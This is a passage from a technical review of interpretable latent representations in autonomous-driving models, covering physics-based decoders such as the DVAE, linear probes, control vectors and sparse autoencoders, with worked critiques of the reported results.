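The network computes this risk map from the same latent as the ego vehicle's plan, so unlike in RCG, the safety labels shape a latent that a driving model uses. Tian and colleagues report better driving scores and collision results on the Bench2Drive benchmark. However, the loss acts on the risk map, not on distances in the latent, so the invertible-map argument applies again. The latent has to contain the ranking in some form, but two equally dangerous scenes can still be far apart in it.

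*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) takes some of its comparisons from real crashes and near misses, and others from physical rules. Within a crash or near miss, a later moment usually counts as riskier than an earlier one, and any moment counts as riskier than normal driving. RCG's crash videos could provide comparisons between earlier and later moments without extra manual labelling. The last three seconds before an impact, sampled ten times a second, contain 435 ordered pairs, whereas RCG typically gets a single label from each road user in the same video. The encoder would have to work with short stretches of movement instead of complete trajectories, which would also bring it closer to something a car could use while driving.

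## Decoders that give latent numbers a physical meaning

Contrastive training does not give the individual latent numbers a physical meaning. A decoder that is a fixed formula for vehicle motion can do so, because the encoder then has to output the quantities that the formula needs.

*Variational Autoencoder-Based Vehicle Trajectory Prediction with an Interpretable Latent Space* (Neumeier, Tollkühn et al., 2021) presents such a model for motorways, the Descriptive Variational Autoencoder (DVAE). Unlike a learned decoder, the DVAE's decoder is a formula with no adjustable weights, so it cannot compensate if the encoder rearranges the latent numbers. If the encoder swapped a sideways shift with an acceleration, the formula would use one as the other, the predicted trajectory would be wrong, and the loss would rise.

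### Three numbers and a lane change

The DVAE predicts the trajectory of one vehicle. Its encoder has nine small recurrent networks, one for that vehicle and one for each of eight neighbouring positions, which process three seconds of positions and speeds. Further layers combine their outputs into a latent of just three numbers. From these, the decoder computes the distance travelled, *x*, and the sideways shift, *y*, over the next five seconds:

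$$x(t) = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} z_1 t^2, \qquad y(t) = z_2\,\big[S(\mu(t-2.5)) - S(-2.5\mu)\big]$$

Here *v*<sub>0</sub> is the current speed, μ = exp(*z*<sub>3</sub>), and S(*u*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−u</sup>) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first latent number is therefore an acceleration. The second sets the size and direction of the sideways movement, with positive values to the left, and the third sets how abrupt that movement is. Training needs no labels for these numbers because the loss only compares the resulting trajectory with the recorded one.

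Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and the encoder outputs −0.5, 3.8 and 0.69. The car slows by 0.5 m/s every second, and μ is 2:

| Time | Distance travelled | Shift to the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 29.8 m | 0.2 m |
| 2 s | 59.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 3 s | 87.8 m | 2.8 m |
| 4 s | 116.0 m | 3.6 m |
| 5 s | 143.8 m | 3.7 m |

The result is a change into the left lane. An analyst can tell this from the three latent numbers alone, without computing the trajectory.

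The second number is slightly harder to interpret than it looks, because the total shift after five seconds is *z*<sub>2</sub> × tanh(1.25μ), which is close to *z*<sub>2</sub> only if μ is large. With μ at 0.25, the same 3.8 produces a slow drift of 1.15 m. Doubling *z*<sub>2</sub> to 7.6 and halving μ gives a drift of 1.18 m along nearly the same path. For gentle movements, then, it is hard to recover the two numbers separately from the trajectory.

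### Accuracy on German motorways

Neumeier and colleagues used 130,000 samples from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, with equal shares of lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes. They compared the DVAE with three other models. The first was an ordinary variational autoencoder with the same encoder but a learned decoder, so it had about 215,000 adjustable weights compared with the DVAE's 30,000. The second kept the fixed decoder but dropped the variational part, and the third assumed constant velocity.

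All three learned models had a sideways error of about 2.85 m or less in 95% of cases, roughly half the error of the constant-velocity model. Using the fixed formula instead of a learned decoder therefore reduced accuracy very little. However, the ordinary autoencoder also had to compress the scene into three numbers, which is a severe limit for a model that has no formula. The researchers did not compare the models with the best forecasting models of the time or report errors along the road. An error of 2.85 m is also about three quarters of a lane's width.

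They then used the latent to classify manoeuvres. A prediction counts as lane keeping if μ is below 0.25 or *z*<sub>2</sub> lies between −0.85 and 0.85, and otherwise the sign of *z*<sub>2</sub> gives the direction. The share of each manoeuvre that this rule recognized was:

| Actual manoeuvre | DVAE | Fixed decoder without the variational part |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the left | 71% | 87% |
| Keep lane | 79% | 58% |
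| Change to the right | 79% | 83% |

Both models average 76%. Neumeier and colleagues prefer the DVAE because its errors in *z*<sub>2</sub> are smaller and less biased, and they think the variational loss helps it learn the distribution of the latent numbers more accurately. The KL term also pulls *z*<sub>2</sub> towards zero, where the rule gives "keep lane", so it may make the model recognize more lane keeping and miss more lane changes. Missing a lane change is more dangerous for a car driving behind than wrongly predicting one.

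### Rules that check the latent

Because the numbers have physical meanings, an expert can write rules that reject impossible predictions. Neumeier and colleagues call such a checker a "watch dog" and give one explicit rule, that *z*<sub>2</sub> should stay between −8 and 8. In their data, *z*<sub>2</sub> ranged from about −7.5 to 7.5.

This rule catches gross errors but doesn't limit the actual shift. It rejects a harmless prediction with *z*<sub>2</sub> at 10 and μ at 0.1, where the car drifts 1.2 m in five seconds, but accepts one with *z*<sub>2</sub> at 7.5 and μ at 2, where the car crosses two lanes in the same time. A limit on *z*<sub>2</sub> × tanh(1.25μ) would work better. The paper also proposes rules of this type, which relate latent numbers to each other.

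A rule of this kind cannot catch a prediction that is plausible but wrong. If a car is about to cut in but the encoder outputs zero for *z*<sub>2</sub>, every number is still in its normal range. The paper does not report how many wrong predictions its rule would have caught. It also proposes checking whether the predicted trajectory leaves the road or ends in a collision. Neumeier and Botsch propose the same check in *Representation Learning and Latent Spaces for Trajectory Prediction in Automated Driving*, a short summary of the method. This check is probably the most useful for safety, but it works on the output, so it does not need an interpretable latent.

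### Movements that the formula cannot describe

The formula also cannot represent many real trajectories. Its S-curve is always steepest 2.5 seconds into the prediction, so it cannot describe a car that is already halfway through its lane change at the start. The curve also moves in only one direction, which excludes a driver who starts to change lanes and then swerves back.

The formula also mispredicts hard braking. A car travelling at 20 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² stops after 3.3 seconds. The formula keeps applying the same acceleration, so five seconds after braking begins, the predicted car has rolled more than 8 m backwards. To avoid this, the encoder has to output weaker braking than the driver applies. Hard braking is rare in motorway recordings, so these errors would barely affect the average, but they matter most in an emergency.

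The same research group first kept the fixed decoder and later gave it up. In *A Multidimensional Graph Fourier Transformation Neural Network for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023) combined it with a new scene representation and reported better accuracy than the leading models on highD and on NGSIM, another motorway dataset. In *Prediction and Interpretation of Vehicle Trajectories in the Graph Spectral Domain*, Neumeier, Dorn and colleagues (2023) replaced the decoder because it restricted the predicted paths. Their network predicts how strongly positions vary at different frequencies, over time and between neighbouring vehicles, and a fixed transformation converts this into trajectories. These numbers still have an exact definition, but few people could tell from them that a car is changing lanes. They report errors up to 25% lower than those of existing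 models, but the redesign changed more than the decoder, so this figure does not measure how much the old formula reduced accuracy.

Newer models use less restrictive physics. In *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch, 2025), a network predicts acceleration and yaw rate (how fast the car turns), and a motion model computes the trajectory from them. *A Generalizable Physics-guided Causal Model for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses steering angle, acceleration and wheelbase, and lets the learned values vary over time. Time-varying values allow more kinds of movement, but they give an analyst many more numbers to check. An attention module then combines the result with other features of the scene, so the physical quantities alone no longer determine the forecast.

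Decoders can also correspond to specific manoeuvres. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework for Scene-level Lane-Change Intention* (2026) has separate decoders for keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, and blends their trajectories according to the predicted probability of each. The probabilities are easy to understand, but the blended trajectory may not be. If the model assigns 60% to keeping the lane and 40% to a change that ends 3.75 m to the left, a weighted average ends 1.5 m to the left, with the car straddling the lane marking, which hardly any driver intends.

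### A picture of the road decoded from the latent

A formula for one vehicle's motion leaves out the surrounding traffic. In *Interpretable End-to-End Urban Autonomous Driving With Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Li and Tomizuka include the traffic by decoding the whole latent into a picture. Their model, which drives in the CARLA simulator, compresses camera and lidar images into a latent of 288 numbers, from which a policy chooses the acceleration and steering. A separate decoder turns the same latent into a 64-by-64-pixel bird's-eye picture showing the road and lane markings, the planned route, the ego vehicle in red and other road users in green. The simulator supplies the correct pictures during training, but afterwards the model has to produce them from its sensors alone.

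The decoded picture can help to explain a crash. In one test, the ego vehicle hit another car at an intersection, and the picture did not contain that car. Chen and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the sensor images was to blame, since the car was hardly visible in them. In another test, a vehicle was partly in the ego vehicle's lane, but the picture showed it entirely in its own lane. Almost all vehicles in the training data had kept to their lanes. The first failure suggests a need for better sensor images, and the second for more varied training data.

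The researchers measured the picture's accuracy by the average difference between its pixel values and the correct ones, which was 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1 over 10,000 frames. They consider this highly accurate, but the measure is not sensitive to missing cars. If a car covering 20 pixels is missing and one of the three colour values is completely wrong at each of those pixels, the average difference rises by only 20/(64 × 64 × 3), or 0.0016. The reported error is 20 times as large, so several cars could be missing from a frame with that error. The share of vehicles within, say, 20 m that appear in the right place would be more useful to an analyst.

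Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the picture provides no intuition about how the model makes its decisions. Like a linear probe, the picture can show something that the policy doesn't use. Suppose that in ordinary traffic two latent numbers both rise when there is a car ahead. The picture decoder uses only the first, and the policy brakes only when the second exceeds 0.5. The picture then seems to explain the braking. But in an unusual scene the numbers might be 0.9 and 0.1, and the ego vehicle would drive into a car that is clearly visible in the picture.

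The paper reports no test of whether the ego vehicle still brakes when the latent is changed to make a car disappear from the picture. It reports that even when trained without the picture, the model drove much better than several standard reinforcement learning algorithms, so the policy can work without it.

### Moving one latent number at a time

Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, tested directly how steering depends on the latent. Their model steers from camera images. A variational autoencoder compresses each image into 32 numbers, and a recurrent network of 19 neurons computes the steering command from them. An automatic tool then examines the latent numbers one by one:

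1. It raises one number by two standard deviations (2σ), lowers it by the same amount, and decodes both versions into images.
2. It subtracts one image from the other and marks the tenth of the pixels with the highest values.
3. A segmentation network, which sorts pixels into classes such as road and car, labels the marked regions. The most frequent class becomes the number's meaning.
4. The tool also feeds both altered latents to the steering network. The impact score is the average of three differences, namely those between each altered command and the original, and the one between the two altered commands.

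For example, if the original command is 3.0 and the altered ones are 4.2 and 2.4, the differences are 1.2, 0.6 and 1.8, and the score is 1.2.

The scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 in the images with the worst 10% of steering errors, and from 0 to 0.5 in the best 10%. The second latent number varied most in the difficult cases. Bairouk and colleagues suggest that it may reflect unexpected conditions or moving obstacles, but they don't identify what it stands for.

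The tool always marks a tenth of the pixels, so it assigns a meaning to every latent number, even one whose effect on the image is invisible. Its scores are also questionable, because the size of each shift depends on σ, the encoder's uncertainty about that number in that particular image. A number that carries a lot of information usually has a small σ. It might range from −2 to 2 across scenes but have a σ of 0.05, in which case the tool moves it by only 0.1. An unused number typically has a σ near 1 and moves by 2. The score can therefore be too low for the numbers that matter most. It may also be high in difficult images simply because the encoder is less certain there, which makes the shifts larger.

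Testing numbers separately misses effects that appear only when several change together. Suppose the steering command changes by max(0, *z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> − 3), both numbers are 0, and σ is 1. Raising either number alone to 2 has no effect, so both score zero, but raising both to 2 changes the command by 1. Testing every pair of the 32 numbers, with each number either raised or lowered, would be feasible, taking 1,984 altered latents per image instead of 64. Testing every combination of all 32 in the same way would take over four billion. Control vectors, which the next section covers, avoid this search by moving many numbers at once along a chosen direction.

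Using a variational autoencoder probably made the steering less accurate. The average test error was 4.67, compared with 3.22 for the same steering network with an ordinary image encoder. The gap was almost the same with a larger, more conventional steering network, 4.70 against 3.17. It is uncertain how much accuracy was lost, because the errors varied widely, with standard deviations of about 4, and the figures for the ordinary encoder come from an earlier study.

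### Trajectories retrieved from a motion bank

Forecasting models for city traffic must represent many more kinds of movement than a lane-change formula can describe. The model by Vivekanandan and colleagues stores 4,096 trajectories from its training data in a "motion bank". Each trajectory has an embedding of 128 numbers, and earlier contrastive training placed the embeddings of similarly shaped trajectories close together. To make a forecast, the model computes six query vectors from the recent movements of the target vehicle and its neighbours. Each query selects the stored trajectory whose embedding is closest to it in direction. The decoder then adapts the six trajectories to the scene.

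Before the decoder acts, an analyst can plot these six trajectories and check whether they include, for example, a cut-in. The attention weights also show which road users influenced the selection. On average, about 42% of the weight went to neighbours and less than 8% to the target's own past. Most of the rest went to an empty entry that lets the model ignore its surroundings.

The plot leaves out much of what shapes the final forecast. The model uses lanes and traffic lights only after the selection, so a retrieved trajectory may run through a red light. The decoder also receives the original query vector, which has no readable meaning, along with each trajectory. The training loss doesn't require the final forecast to stay close to the retrieved trajectory either. When the researchers reduced the bank to 11% of its size, the minFDE rose by less than 3%, from 1.27 m to 1.30 m. This suggests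 the decoder can largely make up for a poor selection, which is good for accuracy but makes the retrieved trajectories a less reliable guide to the output.

The comparison below includes MTR, which starts from fixed end points, and two models with learned anchors that an analyst cannot interpret, EDA and DeMo. The last column is the mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a model for giving correct forecasts a high probability:

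| Model | Argoverse 2, minFDE | Argoverse 2, miss rate | Waymo, minFDE | Waymo, miss rate | Waymo, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 1.44 m | 15% | 1.23 m | 13.7% | 0.416 |
| EDA | – | – | 1.17 m | 11.8% | 0.435 |
| DeMo | 1.17 m | 13% | – | – | – |
| Motion bank | 1.33 m | 17% | 1.11 m | 13.9% | 0.286 |

The motion bank does well when only the best of six forecasts counts, but it is much worse at estimating how likely each forecast is. A larger version reaches an mAP of 0.337, still far below the other models in the table. Vivekanandan and colleagues attribute this to the part of the network that assigns probabilities, which they did not calibrate. The result also depends on which trajectories are stored, since reducing the bank to 11% lowered the mAP on Argoverse 2 from 0.290 to 0.204. The models differ in many other ways, so the table cannot isolate the effect of using readable anchors.

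The bank also has limited coverage. Most of its trajectories come from vehicles, and the researchers acknowledge that it represents pedestrians and cyclists only coarsely. Like the driving logs it was built from, it probably contains few emergency manoeuvres.

### From the motion of one car to the gap between two

The DVAE's three numbers and the trajectories in the motion bank describe how one vehicle moves, regardless of where the others are. A lane change 8 m ahead of the ego vehicle and the same lane change on an empty road can have identical values. The DVAE's encoder receives the neighbours' positions but uses them only to predict the movement, and the three numbers do not preserve the gap between vehicles. The three numbers can be named, but they are not ordered by danger and they omit information needed to assess safety.

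An analyst can still calculate danger by combining the predictions for two cars. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s, 12 m behind a car that has just cut in at 16 m/s. The DVAE predicts a constant speed for the car in front and an acceleration of −0.7 m/s² for the ego vehicle. The gap after *t* seconds is 12 − 4*t* + 0.35*t*², which leaves 0.75 m after five seconds. With an acceleration of −0.6 m/s², the cars collide after 4.6 seconds. An error of 0.1 m/s² in one latent number therefore decides whether the forecast contains a crash. Neumeier and colleagues did not report errors for movement along the road, the direction in which this acceleration acts.

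Chen's decoded picture shows the gap, but only to the precision of its pixels, and no single latent number represents it. To get such a number, one could replace the DVAE's constant acceleration with a car-following formula, in which a driver speeds up or slows down to keep a preferred time gap to the car in front. The encoder would then have to output that time gap, and a value of 0.4 seconds would by itself indicate that the driver follows too closely.

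## Reading and steering a trained model: probes and control vectors

A physical decoder makes part of a latent readable by restricting the model before training. Researchers can also search the latent of an already trained model for directions that correspond to familiar properties, then shift the latent along one of them and see how the forecast changes. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) does both for speed, acceleration, direction of travel and type of road user. Wagner's Karlsruhe dissertation, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Motion Forecasting* (2026), explains the method in more detail and tests it at extreme settings.

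### Turning motion into classes

Taş and Wagner studied three forecasting models, RedMotion, Wayformer and HPTR, on Waymo's dataset and on Argoverse 2. The models turn each time step of a road user's past into a vector of 128 numbers. To label these vectors, the researchers sorted the recorded motion into classes:

- Speed is "high" above 50 km/h, "moderate" from 25 to 50 km/h, "low" below that and "backwards" if it is negative.
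- Direction is "straight" if the changes in heading add up to less than 15°, and otherwise "left" or "right". Stationary road users have a class of their own.
- Acceleration depends on the distance travelled, divided by the distance the road user would have covered at its initial speed. A ratio below 0.9 means "decelerating", one above 1.1 means "accelerating", and anything in between means "constant".
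- The type is vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist.

The classes appear to describe the past motion that the model receives, which covers 1.1 s in Waymo's data and 5 s in Argoverse 2, so the acceleration classes are hard to compare between the two datasets. At a constant 20 m/s, a car covers 22 m in 1.1 s, and it counts as decelerating only if it falls more than 2.2 m short. That takes braking at over 3.6 m/s² for the whole 1.1 s, and gentler braking is labelled "constant". Over 5 s, braking at over 0.8 m/s² is enough. This difference may partly explain why 65% of the road users in Waymo's data are labelled "constant", but only 17% of those in Argoverse 2.

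The speed classes also have a problem. In Argoverse 2, 24% of road users are classified as moving backwards. Since 51% are stationary, most of the 24% are probably parked cars with a slightly negative measured speed.

### What the probes recover

Taş and Wagner trained one linear probe per property during the forecasting model's training. The gradient of a probe's loss stops at the latent, so it updates only the probe's weights and does not affect what the forecasting model learns. In RedMotion, they attached probes after each of the three modules of the past-motion encoder.

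| Property | Argoverse 2, most common class | Argoverse 2, probe accuracy | Waymo, most common class | Waymo, probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 53% | 70–76% | 62% | 91–95% |
| Acceleration | 52% | 55–70% | 65% | 76–80% |
| Direction | 51% | 75–80% | 49% | 70–80% |
| Type | – | 94–100% | – | 99.8–100% |

The accuracies are approximate ranges from the published curves, which show probe accuracy during training, so the final values should lie near the upper ends. The Argoverse 2 results cover all three models, which scored about the same, though Wayformer was slightly better on acceleration and slightly worse on type. The Waymo results cover only RedMotion, where all three modules gave similar accuracies.

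The result for acceleration is the weakest. Always predicting "constant" would be right 65% of the time on Waymo's data, and the trained probe reaches 80% at best. The results for speed and type are much clearer, but the models receive past speeds and positions as inputs, so it would be surprising if the encoder had lost this information. Taş and Wagner report no probe on the raw inputs, so we cannot tell whether the encoder makes these properties any easier to read.

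They interpret the accuracies as a sign of neural collapse, in which training shrinks each class to a tight cluster around its centre. By their own measure, the clustering seems weaker than that. The measure divides the average variance within two classes by the squared distance between their centres, so fully collapsed classes would score 0. The speed classes score 0.95 on Waymo's data and 2.46 on Argoverse 2. The classes can still be linearly separable, because most of the spread may lie in directions that don't matter for telling them apart.

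### Building a control vector from opposing examples

A control vector for speed takes five steps:

1. Collect pairs of examples, one with low speed and one with high speed.
2. Run both through the encoder and take the latent of the last time step, after the last of the three modules.
3. Subtract the low-speed latent from the high-speed one.
4. Apply principal component analysis to these differences and keep only the first component, a direction *v* of length 1.
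5. When the model makes a forecast, add a multiple of *v* to the latent of every past time step and let the decoder continue as usual.

The last step changes each latent *z* to

$$z' = z + \tau v$$

where τ is the strength. The other three vectors run from decelerating to accelerating, from left to right and from pedestrian to vehicle.

Step 4 can return the wrong direction. Wagner defines *v* as the direction in which the differences have the greatest variance, but calculating variance normally involves subtracting the mean, which removes whatever all the differences share. Suppose a latent has two numbers and three pairs give the differences (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Every fast example is 4 higher in the first number, so the first axis is the direction of speed. But the differences vary only in the second number, so the analysis returns the second axis. The method works if the speed gap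 varies from pair to pair, or if the software doesn't subtract the mean. Averaging the differences instead would avoid the problem.

Three of the four vectors are almost the same. The angle between the speed and acceleration vectors is 11.5°, and the type vector lies within 11° of both. Taş and Wagner find this plausible, since vehicles are faster than pedestrians and accelerating leads to higher speed. The names are therefore largely interchangeable, and turning a "pedestrian" into a "vehicle" mostly means making it faster.

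### What happens to the forecast

In an Argoverse 2 scene at an intersection, applying the acceleration vector at a strength of −20 makes the model predict that a car will brake hard, while +100 makes it predict only a moderate increase in speed. In a Waymo scene, applying the speed vector at +100 raises a car's predicted speed and also changes its predicted route so that it still follows a lane, which means the decoder is evidently still using the map.

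To test this more systematically, the researchers varied the strength of RedMotion's speed vector on Waymo's data and measured the relative change in predicted speed, within a range of ±50%. The change followed the strength closely, with a correlation of 0.988.

Taş and Wagner then tried to improve the vector with sparse autoencoders. These re-encode a latent as a list of numbers, only a few of which are active at a time, and reconstruct the latent from that list. Ideally, each active number stands for one feature instead of a mixture. They subtracted the sparse versions of the opposing examples, took the first principal component of the differences and decoded it back to 128 numbers. The autoencoder isn't needed afterwards, and steering adds about 1 ms to a forecast that takes 50 ms.

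The best standard autoencoder, with 128 sparse numbers, raised the correlation from 0.988 to 0.993. It also made the scale convenient, because a strength of −50 reduces the speed by roughly 50%. This change of scale accounts for some of the larger differences in the paper. One alternative autoencoder has a correlation of 0.991 but an R² of −0.057, apparently because R² here measures the distance from an exact one-to-one relation. Multiplying that autoencoder's control vector by a constant would correct most of the shortfall in R².

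As printed, the decoding formula also adds the decoder's constant offset to the control vector. Subtracting one decoded latent from another would cancel the offset. Adding the offset shifts all four vectors in the same direction, which is unrelated to speed or type.

Taş and Wagner also used the speed vector to correct forecasts for slower traffic. They created this traffic artificially by taking the first half of each recorded future and stretching it to the full eight seconds:

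| Strength | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | Overlap rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.27 m | 4.62 m | 58.0% | 22.0% |
| −30 | 1.69 m | 2.87 m | 22.4% | 17.9% |
| −50 | 1.17 m | 1.80 m | 23.6% | 17.4% |
| −70 | 1.81 m | 2.04 m | 30.2% | 18.9% |

These are large improvements, but the test is easy because every road user slows down by the same factor, and the researchers knew that factor when they chose the steering strength. Stretching the model's forecasts in time by the same factor, without changing the latent, might work just as well, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

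### Where steering breaks down

The speed vector works well on Waymo's data, but on Argoverse 2 it hardly works for slowing down. It reduced the predicted speed by at most 3%, and the correlation was 0.877, even though the researchers had shortened the past motion to match Waymo's data. They attribute this to the less separable latent representation, since the speed probe reached only 75.3% on this model, compared with 94.5% on Waymo's. With only two models to compare, the many other differences between the datasets could also be responsible.

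The correlation also depends on the choice of examples for the vector. On Waymo's data, it is 0.993 when the slow examples are below 25 km/h and the fast ones above 50 km/h, and 0.994 when the fast ones are instead between 25 and 50 km/h. It falls to 0.355 when the slow examples are between 25 and 50 km/h and the fast ones above 50 km/h. The vector may therefore mostly separate road users that are barely moving from the rest.

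Steering can also change the wrong property. When Taş and Wagner applied a strong right-turn control to a car that was turning left, the forecast car stopped. They suspect that the control cancelled out the left turn, resulting in a past with almost no movement. The angles between the vectors suggest a simpler explanation. The direction vector lies at 122.6° to the speed vector, so a strength of 100 towards the right also moves the latent by about 54 against the direction of higher speed. This would also explain why the left-turn control made the car accelerate. However, the published angles may come from a different dataset than the example.

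Wagner later tested the speed vector at strengths from −200 to 200, measuring jerk and tortuosity, which describes how winding a path is. Both reach the level of recorded trajectories at a strength of about 60 and level off above that. At −200, pedestrian forecasts have a tortuosity above 2, which Wagner considers unrealistic because a U-turn has a tortuosity of about 1.6. But the recorded pedestrian paths already average 1.87, so this comparison exaggerates the problem. He recommends checking both measures whenever someone steers a model, but neither detects collisions.

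### Readable and steerable are different properties

The probes can read speed from the latent, and the control vectors show that moving the latent in a certain direction changes the forecast. A readable property can still be harder to control in one layer than in another. Probes recover speed about equally well from all three of RedMotion's modules, but a speed vector built after the first module gives a correlation of 0.959 and an R² of 0.654, compared with 0.993 and 0.984 after the last.

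Successful steering does not prove that a model normally uses the steered direction. Suppose a decoder computes speed as 10*p* + 10*q* from two latent numbers, but *q* is zero in all real traffic. Raising *q* makes the forecast faster, although no ordinary forecast depends on it. Taking the direction from real examples makes this less likely, but a large steering strength can still push the latent far outside its usual range. On Waymo's data, the centres of RedMotion's speed classes are at most about 11 apart. The plain control vector has length 1, so a strength of 40 would move the latent nearly four times that far, provided that both figures use the same scale.

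To test whether the model normally uses speed, one could remove the speed information by replacing the latent's component along *v* with its average over all road users, then check whether forecasts for fast and slow cars become alike. Swapping this component between two real examples would be better, because every value would come from actual traffic.

### Speed is not danger

Like the DVAE's three numbers, all four properties describe a single road user, but a collision involves two. In the cut-in scene, the car in front drives at 16 m/s and the time to collision is 3 s. Steering that car with a strength of −50 reduces its predicted speed to about 8 m/s and the time to collision to 1 s. The same steering would make the situation safer if the car were behind the ego vehicle, so a direction for speed cannot also be a direction for danger.

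Choosing different labels would not solve the problem in RedMotion, because Taş and Wagner configured it so that the modules they probe and steer receive only the past motion of one road user. The other vehicles and the map enter the model later, so no probe could find the gap between two cars in that latent. An analyst looking for danger would have to examine a later layer.

A linear probe for time to collision would also need careful interpretation. When the gap is closing, a time to collision below 3 s means that

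$$\text{gap} - 3 \times \text{closing speed} < 0,$$

which is a linear rule. If a latent contains the gap and the closing speed as two separate directions, the probe can combine them and succeed, even if the model never does so. A probe on the raw inputs would show how much of its accuracy comes for free. Right of way is different, because it depends on signs, traffic lights and the layout of the junction, and two cars with identical gaps and speeds can have opposite priority. None of the studies described here trains a probe for either property.

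### Where will the other car be?

The closest substitute is a probe for the future positions of surrounding vehicles. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined three models trained on Waymo's data. Two are driving policies, one trained to imitate recorded drivers and the other trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The third, SMART, predicts the motion of many road users. The researchers divided the area around the ego vehicle into 64 square cells and trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy one to four seconds later. They ran the same probes on the raw inputs.

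For the imitating policy, the probe on the latent beat the one on the raw inputs, so the policy learns something about where others are going. But the latent probe's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, stayed below 10%. This score is strict because it gives rarely occupied cells the same weight as frequently occupied ones. The probe on the latent of the policy trained by reinforcement learning scored higher, although that policy's raw inputs were also easier to predict from.

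With more training data, the latents favoured vehicles that would be close to the ego vehicle a second later. But among nearby vehicles, they did not clearly favour approaching ones over those moving away. A latent ordered by danger would need to distinguish the two.

Jeon and colleagues then looked at the seconds before simulated collisions. In the imitating policy, the probe's signal near the ego vehicle rose clearly only in the last ten steps, or one second, which they consider too late to avoid a crash. Part of the delay may be geometric, since a car four seconds from impact is often not near the ego vehicle yet. The cells are also 12.5 m wide, so a car 3 m ahead and a car 12 m ahead usually fall into the same one. The probe therefore cannot show whether the latent separates a narrow gap from a comfortable one.

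For a test of whether the policy uses these predictions, they took the probe's weights for a chosen cell and added them to the latent of one surrounding vehicle. In some scenes, this placed the vehicle in the ego vehicle's path. In others, it corrected a wrong prediction. A second probe, further along in the network, read out the ego vehicle's plan before and after:

| Model | Scenes | Scenes in which the decoded plan changed |
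|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 59 | 36 (61%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 58 | 37 (64%) |
| SMART | 64 | 40 (63%) |

This experiment gives better evidence about danger than steering a single car's speed does, because it changes what the latent encodes about one vehicle and measures the effect on another. But the "plan" is a probe's reading of a later latent, not the steering and acceleration that the policy outputs. The main results also include no comparison with random directions of the same length, so we don't know how many plans would have changed under any disturbance of that size. Only 34 of the 181 scenes tested whether a corrected prediction improves the plan.

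In a separate experiment that did not involve latents, the researchers removed all other vehicles from the simulation. The policies left the road more often and made less progress, though driving should have become easier. Their output clearly depends on surrounding vehicles, but partly in ways unrelated to avoiding them.

### Sparse autoencoders in an end-to-end planner

End-to-end planners compute a driving plan directly from camera images. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted sparse autoencoders into two such planners, GTRS and iPad, which both rate many candidate trajectories. GTRS has a separate output for each part of the rating, including collisions, time to collision, progress and traffic lights, so an analyst can check which autoencoder features influence which part.

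The researchers placed the autoencoder just before these outputs and looked at the scenes that activated each of its neurons most. Several neurons responded to a car ahead and differed in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour. To measure a neuron's influence, they replaced its value with its average over the dataset and recorded how much each part of the rating changed. This resembles the removal test described above and reveals more about how the model normally uses the neuron than adding a large vector does.

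For the highest-rated trajectories, the "car ahead" neurons affected every part of the rating. For trajectories likely to hit the car in front, they affected the collision and time-to-collision outputs much more strongly, as one would hope. But one of these neurons, neuron 58, also affected the traffic-light output. A close car ahead often means a junction is nearby, and the planner seems to have learned this correlation. It might therefore misjudge a red light when no car is waiting there. Motzkus and Bernhard report that switching off neurons linked to errors improved driving scores without retraining.

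They also found that removing iPad's rear camera left the neurons unchanged. If the planner does not use that camera, the latent cannot represent a car approaching quickly from behind unless another camera shows it.

Reconstruction accuracy is a poor guide to whether an autoencoder preserves the information that matters for driving. In GTRS, an autoencoder with 256 neurons reproduced 99.5% of the latent's variance and led to a driving score of 0.497. One with 1,024 neurons, 128 of them active at a time, reproduced slightly less of the variance, 99.2%, but led to a higher score of 0.552. Even the last half per cent of the variance may contain information the planner needs. The comparison doesn't include GTRS without an autoencoder, so it doesn't show how much adding one reduces performance.

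Researchers have also applied probes to vision-language-action models, which combine a language model with driving. In *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026), linear probes read the navigation command, such as "turn left", from the first layer with 95% to 98% accuracy in merging and traffic-sign scenes. The command hardly varies in scenes of emergency braking, giving way and overtaking, so the probe's results are uninformative there. A probe for danger would be most useful in these scenes, but it would need labels other than the command.

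### Simulated road users with a safety channel

Researchers can also build a safety direction into the latent instead of searching for one. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) does this for simulated road users, which companies need to test self-driving cars. Each road user has a latent of four numbers, called channels, for safety, staying on the road, speed and acceleration. A generator turns the latent, the recent past and the map into a trajectory.

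The safety channel gets its meaning from a formula. For each recorded trajectory, the researchers add up penalties for collisions, for being close to the nearest object and for a short time to collision, and give later moments less weight. The negative of this sum is the safety score, so higher is safer. They subtract the typical score for the scene and rescale the result to a standard score *G*. The channel's value during training is

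$$\lambda = G + \eta,$$

where η is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The generator learns to produce the recorded trajectory from λ. Later, a user can choose a value for λ and get a more or less careful driver.

The noise is as large as the differences between drivers. A driver who is one standard deviation safer than average for the scene gets a λ of 1 on average, but an average driver will get a higher value in 24% of comparisons. Subtracting the typical score for the scene also makes the channel measure the driver's caution rather than the scene's danger. A careful driver at a dangerous junction can have the same λ as a careful driver on an empty road.

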